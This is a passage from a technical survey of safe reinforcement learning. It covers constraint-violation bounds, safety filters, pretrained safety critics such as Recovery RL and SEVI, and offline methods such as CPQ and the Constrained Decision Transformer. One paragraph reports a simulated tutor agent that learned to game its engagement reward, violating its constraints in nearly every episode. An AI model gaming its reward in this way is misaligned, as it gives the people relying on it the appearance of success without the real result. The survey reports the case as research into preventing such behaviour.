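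If cumulative violation grew as the square root of time, half of it would occur in the first quarter of training, because √(1/4) = 1/2, and almost a third in the first tenth. If it grew as t^0.93, only 28% would occur in the first quarter, compared with 25% for an agent that never improves. But an upper bound limits how much violation can accumulate without determining when it happens. For example, a bound of 10√t allows a total violation of 1,000 over 10,000 episodes. An agent that is safe for 9,990 episodes and then exceeds the safety limit by 100 in each of the last ten stays within the bound.

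That agent satisfies the bound after every episode, so even a guarantee that holds throughout training does not force violations to come early. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind, with large explicit constants. For a problem with ten states, two actions, one constraint and a cost of at most 1 per step, over 100 million episodes and with 80% confidence, the bound is higher than the greatest violation possible until about episode 65 million, so it is no evidence about the first thousand episodes. Agents can do far better than such worst-case figures, and Müller and colleagues found the settings from their own theorem overly pessimistic in simulation.

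The nearly constant bound in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* is stronger and does limit when violations can occur. The algorithm's settings depend on the number of episodes so far, not on the planned length, so a longer run only adds episodes at the end, and those can add very little violation. In a long enough run, most of the violation, if there is any, must therefore come early. The agent gives up reward in exchange. Its safety margin shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about 64 times as many episodes, and the bound on its lost reward grows as T^(5/6), where T is the number of episodes, instead of √T.

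All these proofs concern tables or linear models. Bharadhwaj and colleagues bound the chance of failure after each policy update for their method, which uses neural networks. The bound equals the permitted chance of failure, plus a sampling error, minus a term for the critic's pessimism, plus a term for how much the policy has changed. The last term is √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)², where δ limits the size of the policy change and ε measures how much the new policy's actions can alter the expected cost in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this term is 14, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound is therefore informative only if updates are tiny or the critic is very pessimistic.

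### Starting from a known safe policy

An agent can avoid early violations altogether if it starts with a safe policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) and *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) proved this for two similar algorithms. In DOPE, the agent starts with a baseline policy and knows that policy's expected cost, C_b, which must be strictly below the limit b. For the delivery robot, the baseline might be to drive slowly along the middle of the corridor and stop whenever anyone comes near.

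At first the agent only runs the baseline and records what happens. When it has enough data, it switches to policies of its own, but it now adds the margin instead of subtracting it:

estimated cost = average observed cost + margin

The shortcut past the doorway has an observed cost of 0.5 and a margin of 0.8, so it now counts as 1.3. The agent runs a policy only if the policy's expected total of these inflated costs is within the limit. The margins are wide enough to cover the estimation errors with high probability, so the true expected cost is also within the limit. The agent can still try some little-known actions because the baseline's expected cost is below the limit. To keep the agent from sticking to the baseline, the algorithm also raises the estimated reward of rarely tried actions and plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data.

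The room below the limit determines how long the first stage lasts:

number of baseline episodes ≈ S² × A × H⁴ / (b − C_b)²

A is the number of actions, and the formula again leaves out constants and logarithms. Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a problem with three states, two actions and six steps per episode, with a limit of 3 and a baseline cost of 0.6. The formula gives about 4,000 episodes for this problem. It gives about 550,000 for a model of media streaming with 21 buffer levels, ten steps, a limit of 5 and a baseline cost of 1. Halving the gap between the limit and the baseline cost would make either stage four times as long. In their simulations DOPE never violated the constraint, while an optimistic algorithm from Efroni and colleagues violated it heavily. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later reduced the loss of reward and again found no violations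 in a simulation of 200,000 episodes.

Liu and colleagues also considered an agent that is not given a safe policy and knows only that some policy achieves a certain cost below the limit. They tighten the limit by an amount that shrinks over time, and prove that total violation then stays below a constant, however many episodes the agent runs. But in this total, episodes below the limit offset episodes above it, so an agent could be dangerous for its first month and still satisfy the bound if it is very cautious in the second.

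| Result | Growth of total violation over K episodes | Can safe episodes cancel unsafe ones? | Assumption about safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | √K | No | One exists |
| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian | √K | Yes | One exists with room below the limit |
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | No | One exists with room below the limit |
| Liu and colleagues, Lagrangian | Constant | Yes | One exists, and the agent knows its cost but not the policy |
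| Liu and colleagues, linear programming | Zero | No | The agent knows one and its cost |
| Bura and colleagues | Zero | No | The agent knows one and its cost |

The zero-violation results are the closest that theory comes to lifetime safety without logged data, but they hold only if the states fit in a table, the environment does not change, and the baseline is already known to be safe. In a real building, showing that the baseline is safe takes evidence from earlier operation, although Liu and colleagues show that the agent does not need to know the baseline's exact cost. Theorists are still working on baselines that only narrowly satisfy the constraints. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) analyses how an agent can learn a baseline with a larger margin while keeping every episode within the constraints.

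In robotics, a safety filter checks each proposed action against a model of the robot and corrects the action if it would lead to a violation. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), agents that trained with a filter violated constraints in about 0.22% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% for agents that trained without one, depending on the settings. The filtered agents still committed some violations because the filter treated the constraints as slightly soft.

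### Early and late violations in experiments

Exact figures for safety violations early and late in training are rare, because papers tend to plot the curve and tabulate only the final result. *SAFER* (2022) counts violations in each stretch of 1,000 steps and provides some evidence of the early pattern. PARROT, a rival method that starts from a model of behaviour learned from data, had high spikes at the beginning of training, so pretraining alone does not prevent early violations. This fits the paper's earlier finding that PARROT's model rates some unsafe actions as likely.

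*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing why agents fail early. If the cause is ignorance, an agent that loses what it has learned should start failing again. The experiment reset a standard agent during training to correct its excessive caution, and the agent had significantly more failures than one trained without resets. The paper also shows that early violations can have a lasting effect. As the cost limit became stricter, agents that were heavily penalized early on became more cautious, and under a limit of 0.01 the agent settled on not moving at all.

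The number of violations in the first phase depends on the method. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns a model of its environment and adds a penalty to predicted costs where the model is uncertain. On a running task with a speed limit, the agent exceeded the limit in fewer than two of its 100 training episodes, while the other methods had many more violations.

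The safety-filter experiment does not fit this pattern of early violations. Even if an agent without a filter had violated constraints in every step of the first quarter of training, it would still have to violate them in 56% of the remaining steps to reach the lowest overall rate, 67%. To reach an overall rate of 83%, it would have to violate them in 77% of the remaining steps. Those agents had plenty of experience by then, but experience reduces violations only if something in the training teaches the agent to avoid them.

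### When violations come later

In some tasks, the agent has to become skilled before it can do anything dangerous. A humanoid robot will not break a height limit until it can stand, or a speed limit until it can run. *OmniSafe* (2023) trained four algorithms without constraints on speed-limit tasks, and their final average costs were between about 450 and 960 per episode, against a target of 25. A robot moving its joints at random is unlikely to go that fast, so most of this cost must have come as the agents gained skill. Stooke and colleagues also describe an upward pressure on cost as the agent learns to earn reward, and in one of their experiments the cost rose toward the limit from below. In such tasks, a pretrained agent that already runs well may be more dangerous in its first episode than an untrained one.

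Oscillation can spread violations over all of training. The multiplier λ grows with the accumulated excess cost, so it peaks when the cost returns to the limit and the penalty no longer needs to increase. This high penalty pushes the cost well below the limit, λ falls, and the cost rises again. Stooke and colleagues saw this cycle continue throughout training on a task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons. In a small random problem with five states and five actions, Müller and colleagues found that the undamped method kept violating the constraint indefinitely, even though its average error shrank.

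Müller and colleagues report that a larger step size makes the oscillation faster but no smaller, whereas Stooke and colleagues could remove the oscillation with a larger step size, but this reduced reward. One possible reason for the difference is that Stooke and colleagues changed only the multiplier's step size, while Müller and colleagues use the same step size for the multiplier and the policy in their update rules.

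A change in the environment can also bring violations back. Suppose the robot has passed a doorway 10,000 times without incident, and then builders put up a scaffold that it scrapes on every pass, at a cost of 1. After 100 scrapes, the average observed cost is only about 0.01. The margin from the earlier example has shrunk to 0.008, so even the cautious estimate in DOPE stays below 0.02. An agent that weights recent data more heavily would adjust sooner, but it would take longer to become confident in its estimates. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* extends its bound to costs that change from one episode to the next, but the bound is still uninformative for the early episodes.

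Finally, an agent can learn to misbehave because misbehaviour is rewarded, and more training then makes it worse. The agent in *MC-CPO* (2026) is a simulated tutor rewarded for engagement, and one of its actions games the engagement measure. Without constraints, the tutor learned to choose that action almost always, earning a near-maximal return of 0.999 and violating its constraints in nearly every episode. A filter that blocked the action only during evaluation did not change the training. When the constraint was built into training, violations stayed near zero after an initial period, and the return settled at 0.600, about what a safe policy can earn in that environment.

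## Learning to recognise danger from logged violations

An agent that learns online has to hit a wall to discover that walls are dangerous, unless it has already learned this from a record of other robots' accidents. One family of methods therefore pretrains a safety critic on such records to predict which actions are dangerous, and lets the agent learn its task online. A delivery robot trained this way starts work without knowing how to deliver a parcel, but its critic can already predict which actions risk a collision. This split makes sense because danger depends less on the task than reward does. Hitting a wall is just as dangerous wherever the parcel is going, so one accident log can serve many tasks.

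### SQRL and the pretrained safety critic

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained such a critic with a method called SQRL. The agent first learns a policy and a safety critic together on an easier task, in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. It then moves to a harder task. At each step it samples several actions from its policy, uses the critic to discard those with a predicted risk above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If all of them exceed the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

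The critic must be trained on examples of failure, but the risk of an action also depends on what the agent does next. In data from a random policy, even a careful action looks dangerous because reckless ones follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on recent episodes in which it had already screened the actions. During practice they also favoured actions just below the risk threshold, which gave the critic more examples near the border between safe and unsafe.

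Srinivasan and colleagues proved that every policy the agent tries on the harder task keeps its discounted chance of failure within the threshold, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The critic must be exactly right, the practice data must cover every state and action that comes up later, and every safe state must offer an action that can lead to another safe state. Any action that can cause a failure directly must also do so with a probability above the threshold, so the proof does not cover tasks where an action carries a smaller direct risk. They did not rely on these assumptions in their experiments.

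In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot practised running at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. With a safety critic, it fell about 5% of the time while learning, whereas a robot with the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often. In another experiment, a simulated hand had to turn a cube without dropping it. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but the agent without a safety critic became better at turning it.

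SQRL's practice phase still relies on trial and error, so it is not strictly offline pretraining. Srinivasan and colleagues mention car accident records as another possible source of data. Thananjeyan and colleagues' method, Recovery RL, starts from a similar log.

### How Recovery RL works

Recovery RL splits the agent into two policies. The task policy pursues reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy tries only to reduce risk. A safety critic decides which of them acts. The cost c is 1 in a state that violates the constraint and 0 in any other, and a violation ends the episode. The critic learns the recursion

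Qrisk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γrisk × E[Qrisk(s′, a′)]

In a violating state, the second term is zero and the value is 1. In any other state, the value is the average risk at the next step, multiplied by the discount factor γrisk. If γrisk were 1, Qrisk would be the probability of a violation at any later point in the episode. With γrisk at 0.8, if a violation is certain, the value is 0.8 one step before it, 0.33 five steps before and 0.26 six steps before.

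The critic and the recovery policy train on the log before the agent acts. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free kind trains a network to output the action with the lowest predicted risk. The model-based kind learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, then plans 5 to 15 steps ahead and picks the plan with the lowest total risk.

Online, the task policy proposes an action at every step. If its Qrisk is at or below a threshold ε, the agent carries it out. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action instead. (Probabilistic shields apply a similar test, but calculate the risk from a model of the environment.)

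Take a delivery robot with γrisk = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the settings for one of the paper's navigation tasks. A person is standing near a wall, and the task policy proposes speeding through the gap. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the person stays there, which leaves the robot with a risk of 0.6 at the next step, and a 30% chance that the person moves away, which leaves a risk of 0.1. The robot has not hit anything yet, so c = 0, and an accurate critic gives

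Qrisk = 0.8 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.36

This is above 0.3, so the recovery policy takes over and brakes. If the person had been equally likely to stay or move, the value would have been 0.28 and the robot would have sped up. The threshold is therefore not a limit on the probability of a collision. A collision that could happen only at the next step would need a probability above 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5% to trigger the recovery policy.

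The algorithm then stores the step twice. For the critic and the recovery policy, it records the action the robot took, which was braking. For the task policy, it records the action that policy proposed, speeding up, together with the next state and reward that resulted from braking. This relabelling treats the override as part of the environment, so the task policy learns that proposing to speed up near a person slows the robot down. Slow progress earns little reward, so the policy learns to propose something else. Without relabelling, it would never learn what follows from its own proposal and might keep making it.

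After each step, the algorithm updates the task policy, the critic and, if it is model-free, the recovery policy. It updates a model-based recovery policy after each episode instead. The safety data start with the log and grow with the agent's experience, so the critic can improve in places that the log covers poorly.

### What the experiments measured

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in six simulated domains, with ten random seeds each. In four, the agent moved a point past obstacles or through a maze, and in one of these it received only camera images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, in one case while another arm moved in and out of the workspace. They also tested it on a real surgical robot, with three runs per method. The tip of the robot's arm had to come within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles.

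In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On the surgical robot it was 3 times as high, but the comparison there included only two other methods. The model-based version did well in all six simulated domains. The model-free version did much worse when lifting blocks, possibly because the model-based version's planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

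Most of the rivals had the same pretrained critic, so these ratios do not measure the benefit of pretraining. SQRL used the critic both to reject actions and to penalise risk in training, while the other rivals that had it used it only as a penalty. The gain therefore shows that a separate recovery policy is a better way to use a pretrained critic than building it into a single policy. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain, because Thananjeyan and colleagues chose γrisk and ε to suit Recovery RL and gave the rivals the same values. They also tuned these settings on the tasks themselves, which would risk collisions in each trial if a company did it with robots on the job. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned theirs during practice because tuning on the real task would be unsafe.

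A smaller experiment, which removed parts of Recovery RL on one of the block-lifting tasks, shows the benefit of pretraining. Performance dropped a lot when the critic and the recovery policy were not pretrained, but much less when they were pretrained and then not updated online. So on this task, the log already contained most of what the agent needed to know about danger. Without relabelling, the agent rarely succeeded.

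Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied 20,000 logged transitions, 363 of them with violations, but 1,000 transitions were enough for good performance, and results became significantly worse only below that. If the smaller log had the same proportion of violations, it contained about 18. This is encouraging for anyone with few recorded accidents, but the result comes from one simulated task with a few blocks, and many more kinds of violation are possible in a corridor full of people.

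### Why the log must contain violations

A log of safe trips cannot train this critic. If c is 0 at every step, the recursion becomes

Qrisk(s, a) = γrisk × E[Qrisk(s′, a′)]

and a critic that outputs 0 for everything satisfies it perfectly. Such a critic would rate driving into a wall as harmless. The log does not have to show the task done well, or done at all, but it does have to show different ways of failing. In the logs for Recovery RL, between 2% and 17% of the transitions contained a violation.

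Varied examples of violations can be hard to collect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, built their log from two million transitions. Half came from the training of an unconstrained agent, but its failures were much alike, so they took the other half from an agent that acted at random. They then kept only the 100 transitions before each violation and dropped the rest as less relevant to safety. A company could filter years of delivery records in the same way, since most of them show a robot rolling down an empty corridor.

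However, random failures may not be the ones that matter. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) wanted to collect failures that their agent was likely to cause. In simulation, they took a policy that already performed the task moderately well, added noise to its actions and recorded the failures. With a real robot arm, a person steered it into likely failures by remote control, which took 10 to 20 minutes per task. Demonstrations of the task and of recovery brought the total to between 30 and 60 minutes.

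Their method, FARL, also pretrains the task policy. Its comparison is more informative about the warning system than the headline figures for Recovery RL, because the baseline was the same offline-to-online algorithm without a critic or recovery policy. During a million steps of online training on four simulated tasks, FARL had an average of 43.6% fewer failed episodes than the baseline. On three tasks with the real arm, it had 73.1% fewer failures over 50 training episodes. In simulation, however, FARL still had between about 880 and 3,400 failed episodes per task.

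### When the warning comes too late

A warning system can fail because the critic fails to detect a danger or because the recovery policy cannot escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues checked which policy was in control at each violation to distinguish these failures. The table gives their figures for the model-free version and the longest warning its settings allow. This is the number of steps before an inevitable violation at which an accurate critic's estimate would first exceed the threshold.

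| Task | Logged transitions | With a violation | Longest warning (steps) | Violations with recovery active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 2 | 83% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 5 | 72% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 4 | 95% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 6 | 55% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 5 | 0% |

In most of the simulated tasks, the critic had usually recognised the danger, and the recovery policy was already acting when the violation happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the system could call a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn. But a person could do little with two steps' warning. The researchers also note that a late warning counts as a failure of recovery in these figures, so a high percentage of violations during recovery does not prove that the critic is good. On the surgical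 robot, all the violations happened while the task policy was in control, because the critic had not recognised the danger in time.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* traces late warnings back to pretraining. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained a safety policy in simulation, froze it, and let a second policy learn to reach goals under its protection. When the task was to move a cart while balancing a pole on it, every mistake happened with the safety policy active, after the agent had switched to it too late. The number of mistakes depended strongly on the pretraining run. With one of the four pretrained safety policies, the agent made no mistakes in three runs of online learning, while with the worst it made more than 25.

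In a typical failure, several critics trained on the same data disagreed widely shortly before the mistake, which suggests that the situation was rare in pretraining. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose considering this disagreement when deciding whether to switch. Using a stricter threshold to switch earlier eliminated mistakes in every run, but the cart then reached far fewer of its goals.

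*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) applies a similar idea using a single critic that outputs both a risk and its own uncertainty, which is high where there is little relevant training data. The recovery policy takes over if either number is too high, so an action absent from the log can trigger it even if its predicted risk is low. This partly makes up for missing examples of danger, though the critic still trains on recorded failures.

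SEVI was tested on two simulated tasks and on a real arm that had to plug in a USB connector. Each method trained on the real arm in three sessions of three hours. Training with no recovery policy averaged 56 unsafe events per session. An SQRL-style critic with a recovery policy reduced this to 35, and SEVI reduced it to 15. Both used the same recovery policy, so the second reduction came from better decisions about when to switch to it. Without its uncertainty measure, SEVI had 32 unsafe events, only slightly fewer than the SQRL-style critic. SEVI also had the highest final success rate, at 83%. The gains in simulation were smaller, with 30% fewer unsafe events than the SQRL-style critic on one task and 13% fewer on the other.

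Even this critic becomes less reliable when conditions change. After Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, it recognised 57% of the unsafe attempts at the USB task, down from 82%. Shithil and Liu do not claim that the critic prevents all violations.

Another way to improve the warning is to predict the next few steps explicitly. FARL learns a model of the environment, uses it to simulate what the task policy would do next, and adds up the predicted violations. When Li and colleagues replaced this with Recovery RL's critic, failures rose by 14% to 92% across the four simulated tasks. The largest increase was on a task with a rolling ball, where the consequences of an action take time to appear.

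### Does overriding actions block learning?

A common objection to these methods is that an agent cannot learn about actions it is not allowed to try. A task policy that does not know about the override may also keep proposing unsafe actions, so that control switches back and forth and the agent makes no progress. Some evidence supports the objection. The protected cart in Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' study reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an unprotected agent, partly because some goals were close to the edge of the permitted area.

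Zhang and colleagues found a much larger loss for Recovery RL. They trained several methods in Safety Gym, ending each episode at the first violation. The table lists violations during online training, with the final policy's average return in brackets. SAC is a standard algorithm with no constraint, and WCSAC adds a Lagrange multiplier and gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Neither was pretrained.

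| Robot | SAC | WCSAC | Recovery RL | Dead-end avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 12,375 (12.6) | 5,739 (7.8) | 408 (1.2) | 236 (14.1) |
| Car | 14,850 (16.7) | 6,199 (18.7) | 1,006 (1.8) | 786 (15.4) |
| Four-legged | 31,450 (17.0) | 10,825 (1.1) | 546 (7.0) | 706 (7.0) |

Both methods with a pretrained warning system had far fewer violations online than the two without, although the table doesn't count the violations in the log used for pretraining. But Recovery RL learned very little with the point and the car, while Zhang and colleagues' own method did about as well as the unconstrained agent.

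Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each critic predicts. In their account, Recovery RL's critic predicts what will happen if the task policy carries on after the proposed action. An untrained task policy crashes often, so the critic rates many harmless situations as dangerous and the agent never gets to practise in them. Thananjeyan and colleagues define Recovery RL's critic for both policies acting together, which should soften this effect. Zhang and colleagues' critic instead predicts what will happen if the recovery policy takes over after the proposed action. They compare the agent to a learner driver who crashes on narrow roads and concludes that they are all too dangerous, but who could practise there with an expert ready to take the wheel.

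An ideal critic of this kind blocks only actions that lead into dead ends, which are states where every policy leads to a violation. A car too close to a wall to stop in time is in a dead end. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with perfect knowledge of the best recovery policy, the agent never enters a dead end if the threshold is γrisk^H, where H is the largest number of steps between entering a dead end and the violation. With γrisk = 0.8 and H = 5, the threshold is 0.33. Any action that leads into a dead end then has a value of at least 0.33, while an action that leads to a safe state has a value of 0. The proof assumes that actions have no random effects. If effects are random, for example because people may step either way, the values of safe states and dead ends can overlap, and then no threshold separates them.

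*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a 2026 conference paper by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, answers the objection more generally. It considers a perfect safety filter, which allows every action that leaves the agent able to stay safe forever and replaces every other action with a safe one. The filter never interferes with a policy that takes only safe actions, so the best safe policy gets the same return with the filter as without it. The filter also makes every other policy safe, so no policy can get a higher return under it than the best safe policy. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary environments will therefore reach that return with the filter in place, without causing a violation.

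The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and never changes, and that every episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe. The environment's probabilities and rewards must stay the same over time, the rewards must be bounded, and the filter must remain in place after training. The theorem covers only the return the agent eventually reaches, so filtering could still slow learning.

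Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five random seeds. One filter simulated each proposed action and allowed it only if the car could still come to a safe stop afterwards. Agents with this filter had no violations, and their final return matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a filter. On a task that rewards fast driving around a circle inside a walled square, they also learned faster, possibly because they wasted less time on crashes. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety, much like a safety critic. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method, and did not reduce the final return.

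The walls and pillars in these tasks did not move, and the stricter filter could simulate the car's future motion. A delivery robot cannot simulate people in a corridor as reliably, so its filter would have to rely on a learned critic, which may allow dangerous actions and block harmless ones. The theorem does not cover a filter that blocks harmless actions. Such blocking can greatly reduce returns, as it did for Recovery RL in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

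Recovery RL also breaks the assumption of a fixed filter, because it keeps updating the critic and the recovery policy online. For the task policy, this means the environment changes during training. Zhang and colleagues froze both parts to avoid this, as did Li and colleagues. But freezing the critic leaves its mistakes uncorrected. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues, who also froze theirs, suggest training it further online to fix the gaps they found.

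The newer methods also differ in what the task policy learns from an override. Zhang and colleagues relabel actions, as Recovery RL does. FARL, SEVI and the method of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues instead store the action that the robot carried out, and their agents still learn their tasks. These results suggest that relabelling is not always essential, although it was in Thananjeyan and colleagues' block-lifting task.

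## Learning a complete policy from logged data, and why it may still be unsafe

A robot with a pretrained warning system still has to learn to deliver parcels while it is around people. The alternative is to learn the whole policy from the log, so that the robot can make deliveries within its cost limit from its first online episode. This is harder because the policy has to meet the limit before anyone has measured its cost.

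An obvious approach is to penalise predicted cost with a Lagrange multiplier and add a second constraint that keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these constraints can conflict. If half the log comes from reckless drivers, a policy that stays close to the log will sometimes drive recklessly. Deleting the reckless trips removes the conflict but also discards the fastest deliveries, parts of which may have been safe. In their experiments, one method with both constraints used a separate multiplier for each, and the two multipliers rose in turns until reward had little influence on the policy.

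### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

Xu and colleagues instead propose Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), which treats out-of-distribution actions as dangerous and does not count any reward reached through a dangerous action. It has no explicit rule about staying close to the logged data.

The cost critic learns by minimising this loss:

cost loss = average of (Qc(s, a) − [c + γ × Qc(s′, a′)])² − α × average of Qc(s, ã)

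The first average is the usual error in the Bellman equation over the logged steps, where a′ is the current policy's action in the next state. The second average is over actions ã that the policy proposes in logged states but that the log does not support. Because of the minus sign, training can lower the loss by raising the predicted cost of these actions. The weight α grows until their average predicted cost reaches 1.5 times the cost limit.

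Xu and colleagues first train a variational autoencoder to detect out-of-distribution actions. This network compresses each logged action into a short code and reconstructs the action from it. Training keeps the codes of logged actions close to a standard bell curve. CPQ counts a proposed action as out-of-distribution if its code lies too far from that curve.

The reward critic has its own loss:

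reward loss = average of (Qr(s, a) − [r + γ × safe(s′, a′) × Qr(s′, a′)])²

Here safe(s′, a′) is 1 if Qc(s′, a′) is at most the cost limit b, and 0 otherwise. The policy learns to choose actions with a high value of safe(s, a) × Qr(s, a). This objective needs no Lagrange multiplier. Xu and colleagues found that using one worked poorly in preliminary experiments, because the inflated costs also raise the estimated costs of legitimate actions near the edge of the data.

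Suppose the limit is 10, γ is 0.9, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for a step that brings it behind a person. In the next state, its current policy assigns equal probability to slowing down, which the logged drivers did thousands of times, and speeding through the gap beside the wall, which none of them did.

| Action in the next state | Predicted reward | Predicted cost without the penalty | Predicted cost with the penalty |
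|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Speed through the gap | 50 | 2 | 15 |

Without the penalty, both actions pass the safety test, and the reward critic's target is 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 50) = 37. With α at 0.5, the gap contributes −1 to the cost loss when its predicted cost is 2 and −7.5 when its predicted cost is 15, so minimising the loss raises the predicted cost. The log has no outcome for the gap that would lower the prediction. Once the predicted cost reaches 15, the gap fails the safety test, and the target falls to 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 30 + 0) = 14.5. In the policy update, slowing down scores 30 and the gap scores 0, so the policy shifts towards slowing down and the target rises to 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.

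A score of zero works as a penalty only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. If the robot received a negative reward for every second of a delivery, safe actions could have negative values, and a forbidden action with a score of zero would rank above them.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the predicted cost of out-of-distribution actions exceeds the limit. But their formula divides by the action's probability in the log, so the proof covers actions that are rare in the log but not those that never occur there. They tested CPQ on three simulated running and walking robots, using a log that came half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ met the limit and earned more reward than methods that combine a multiplier with a closeness constraint. Its cost sometimes fell below the limit because the autoencoder had flagged ordinary actions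 as unfamiliar. The cost in these tasks was motor torque, which a robot uses at every step, so every logged step provided useful training data for the cost critic, whereas a log of collisions provides much less.

### The Constrained Decision Transformer

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents CDT, a method that uses no critics. CDT trains a return-conditioned policy, which takes desired totals of reward and cost as inputs and imitates logged behaviour that achieved them. The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its input is a sequence of recent steps, each with a state, an action, and target totals of reward and cost for the rest of the episode.

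During training, the targets are the reward and cost that the logged trajectory went on to accumulate. The network outputs a probability distribution over actions and minimises

loss = −log π(logged action | recent steps and targets) − weight × entropy of π

The first term trains the network to give the logged action a high probability. The entropy term keeps it from putting too much probability on any single action. The network learns what the behaviour policy tended to do in episodes that went on to collect, say, a reward of 300 and a cost of 20.

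When the robot runs the policy, the operator sets the two initial targets, and the program reduces them after every step:

next target reward = target reward − reward received
next target cost = target cost − cost received

Suppose the operator asks for a reward of 300 and a cost of 20. If the first step brings a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the targets for the second step are 298 and 19. If the robot has earned 200 at a cost of 17 halfway through the round, the targets are 100 and 3, and the policy imitates drivers who went on to earn 100 at a further cost of 3. The operator can change the cost limit without retraining the policy, which CPQ does not allow. Wachi and colleagues adjust the two initial targets online.

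However, a policy given a target cost of 20 may still exceed it. The training loss measures only how well the network predicts logged actions, and training never compares the policy's actual cost with the requested one. Small imitation errors can also take the robot into states that the log does not cover, where the network has no data on which actions would meet the target. If the robot exceeds the target, the remaining target becomes negative. No logged trajectory has a negative remaining cost, so the network has no examples to follow just when the robot most needs to be careful. Some logged episodes also had a low cost only because the driver was lucky, so imitating them may not keep the cost low.

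The reward and cost targets can also conflict. Suppose the most rewarding logged trip with a cost of at most 20 earned 300 at a cost of 18. No logged trip matches a request for a reward of 400 at a cost of 20, and the policy may exceed the cost target to get more reward. Liu and colleagues address this by adding relabelled copies of good trajectories to the data. For a request like this one, they copy the most rewarding logged trip that stays within the requested cost. Here, they would add 100 to the copy's target reward and 2 to its target cost at every step, then train on it. The policy learns to answer such requests with the best safe trip in the log, though in this example it would aim for a cost of 18 when asked for 20.

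In experiments on five tasks with a cost limit of 10, CDT's average costs were between 4.5 and 8.8. A simpler version, which only added a cost target to an existing return-conditioned method, averaged 44 and reached 118 on one task. The relabelled copies kept CDT's cost below the limit as the target reward rose; without them, the cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit. Raising the target cost generally raised the actual cost, which levelled off at about the highest cost in the log. An operator can therefore use the target to adjust the actual cost, but only approximately.

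### Too risky and too cautious

Liu and colleagues tested offline methods on their DSRL datasets and found that CPQ failed in opposite ways on different tasks. They express cost as a multiple of the limit and scale reward from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest values observed for the task. On a button-pressing task with a simulated car, CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the limit. On the driving tasks, its cost and reward were both almost zero, which means that the vehicle stayed safe by accomplishing very little.

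Liu and colleagues' explanation is that an error in predicted cost matters more than a similar error in predicted reward. If a critic overestimates the reward of every action by 10, the best action is still the best. Cost, however, is compared with a fixed limit. Suppose a policy's true expected cost is 24, the limit is 20 and the critic's estimate is 18. A Lagrange multiplier will then fall towards zero, and training will maximize reward even though the policy is already unsafe. If the true cost is 15 and the estimate is 22, the multiplier will keep rising until the policy is conservative enough to bring the estimate down to the limit.

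Off-policy evaluation means estimating a policy's cost without running it. The estimate usually comes from a critic, whose errors spread from step to step. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) add in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the errors can also compound across training rounds if an algorithm repeats the estimate in each one.

One could try to avoid the estimate by keeping the policy so close to the behaviour policy that their costs must be similar. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, prove a bound of this kind:

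extra cost ≤ (largest cost of a step + γ × A) × √(2δ) / (1 − γ)²

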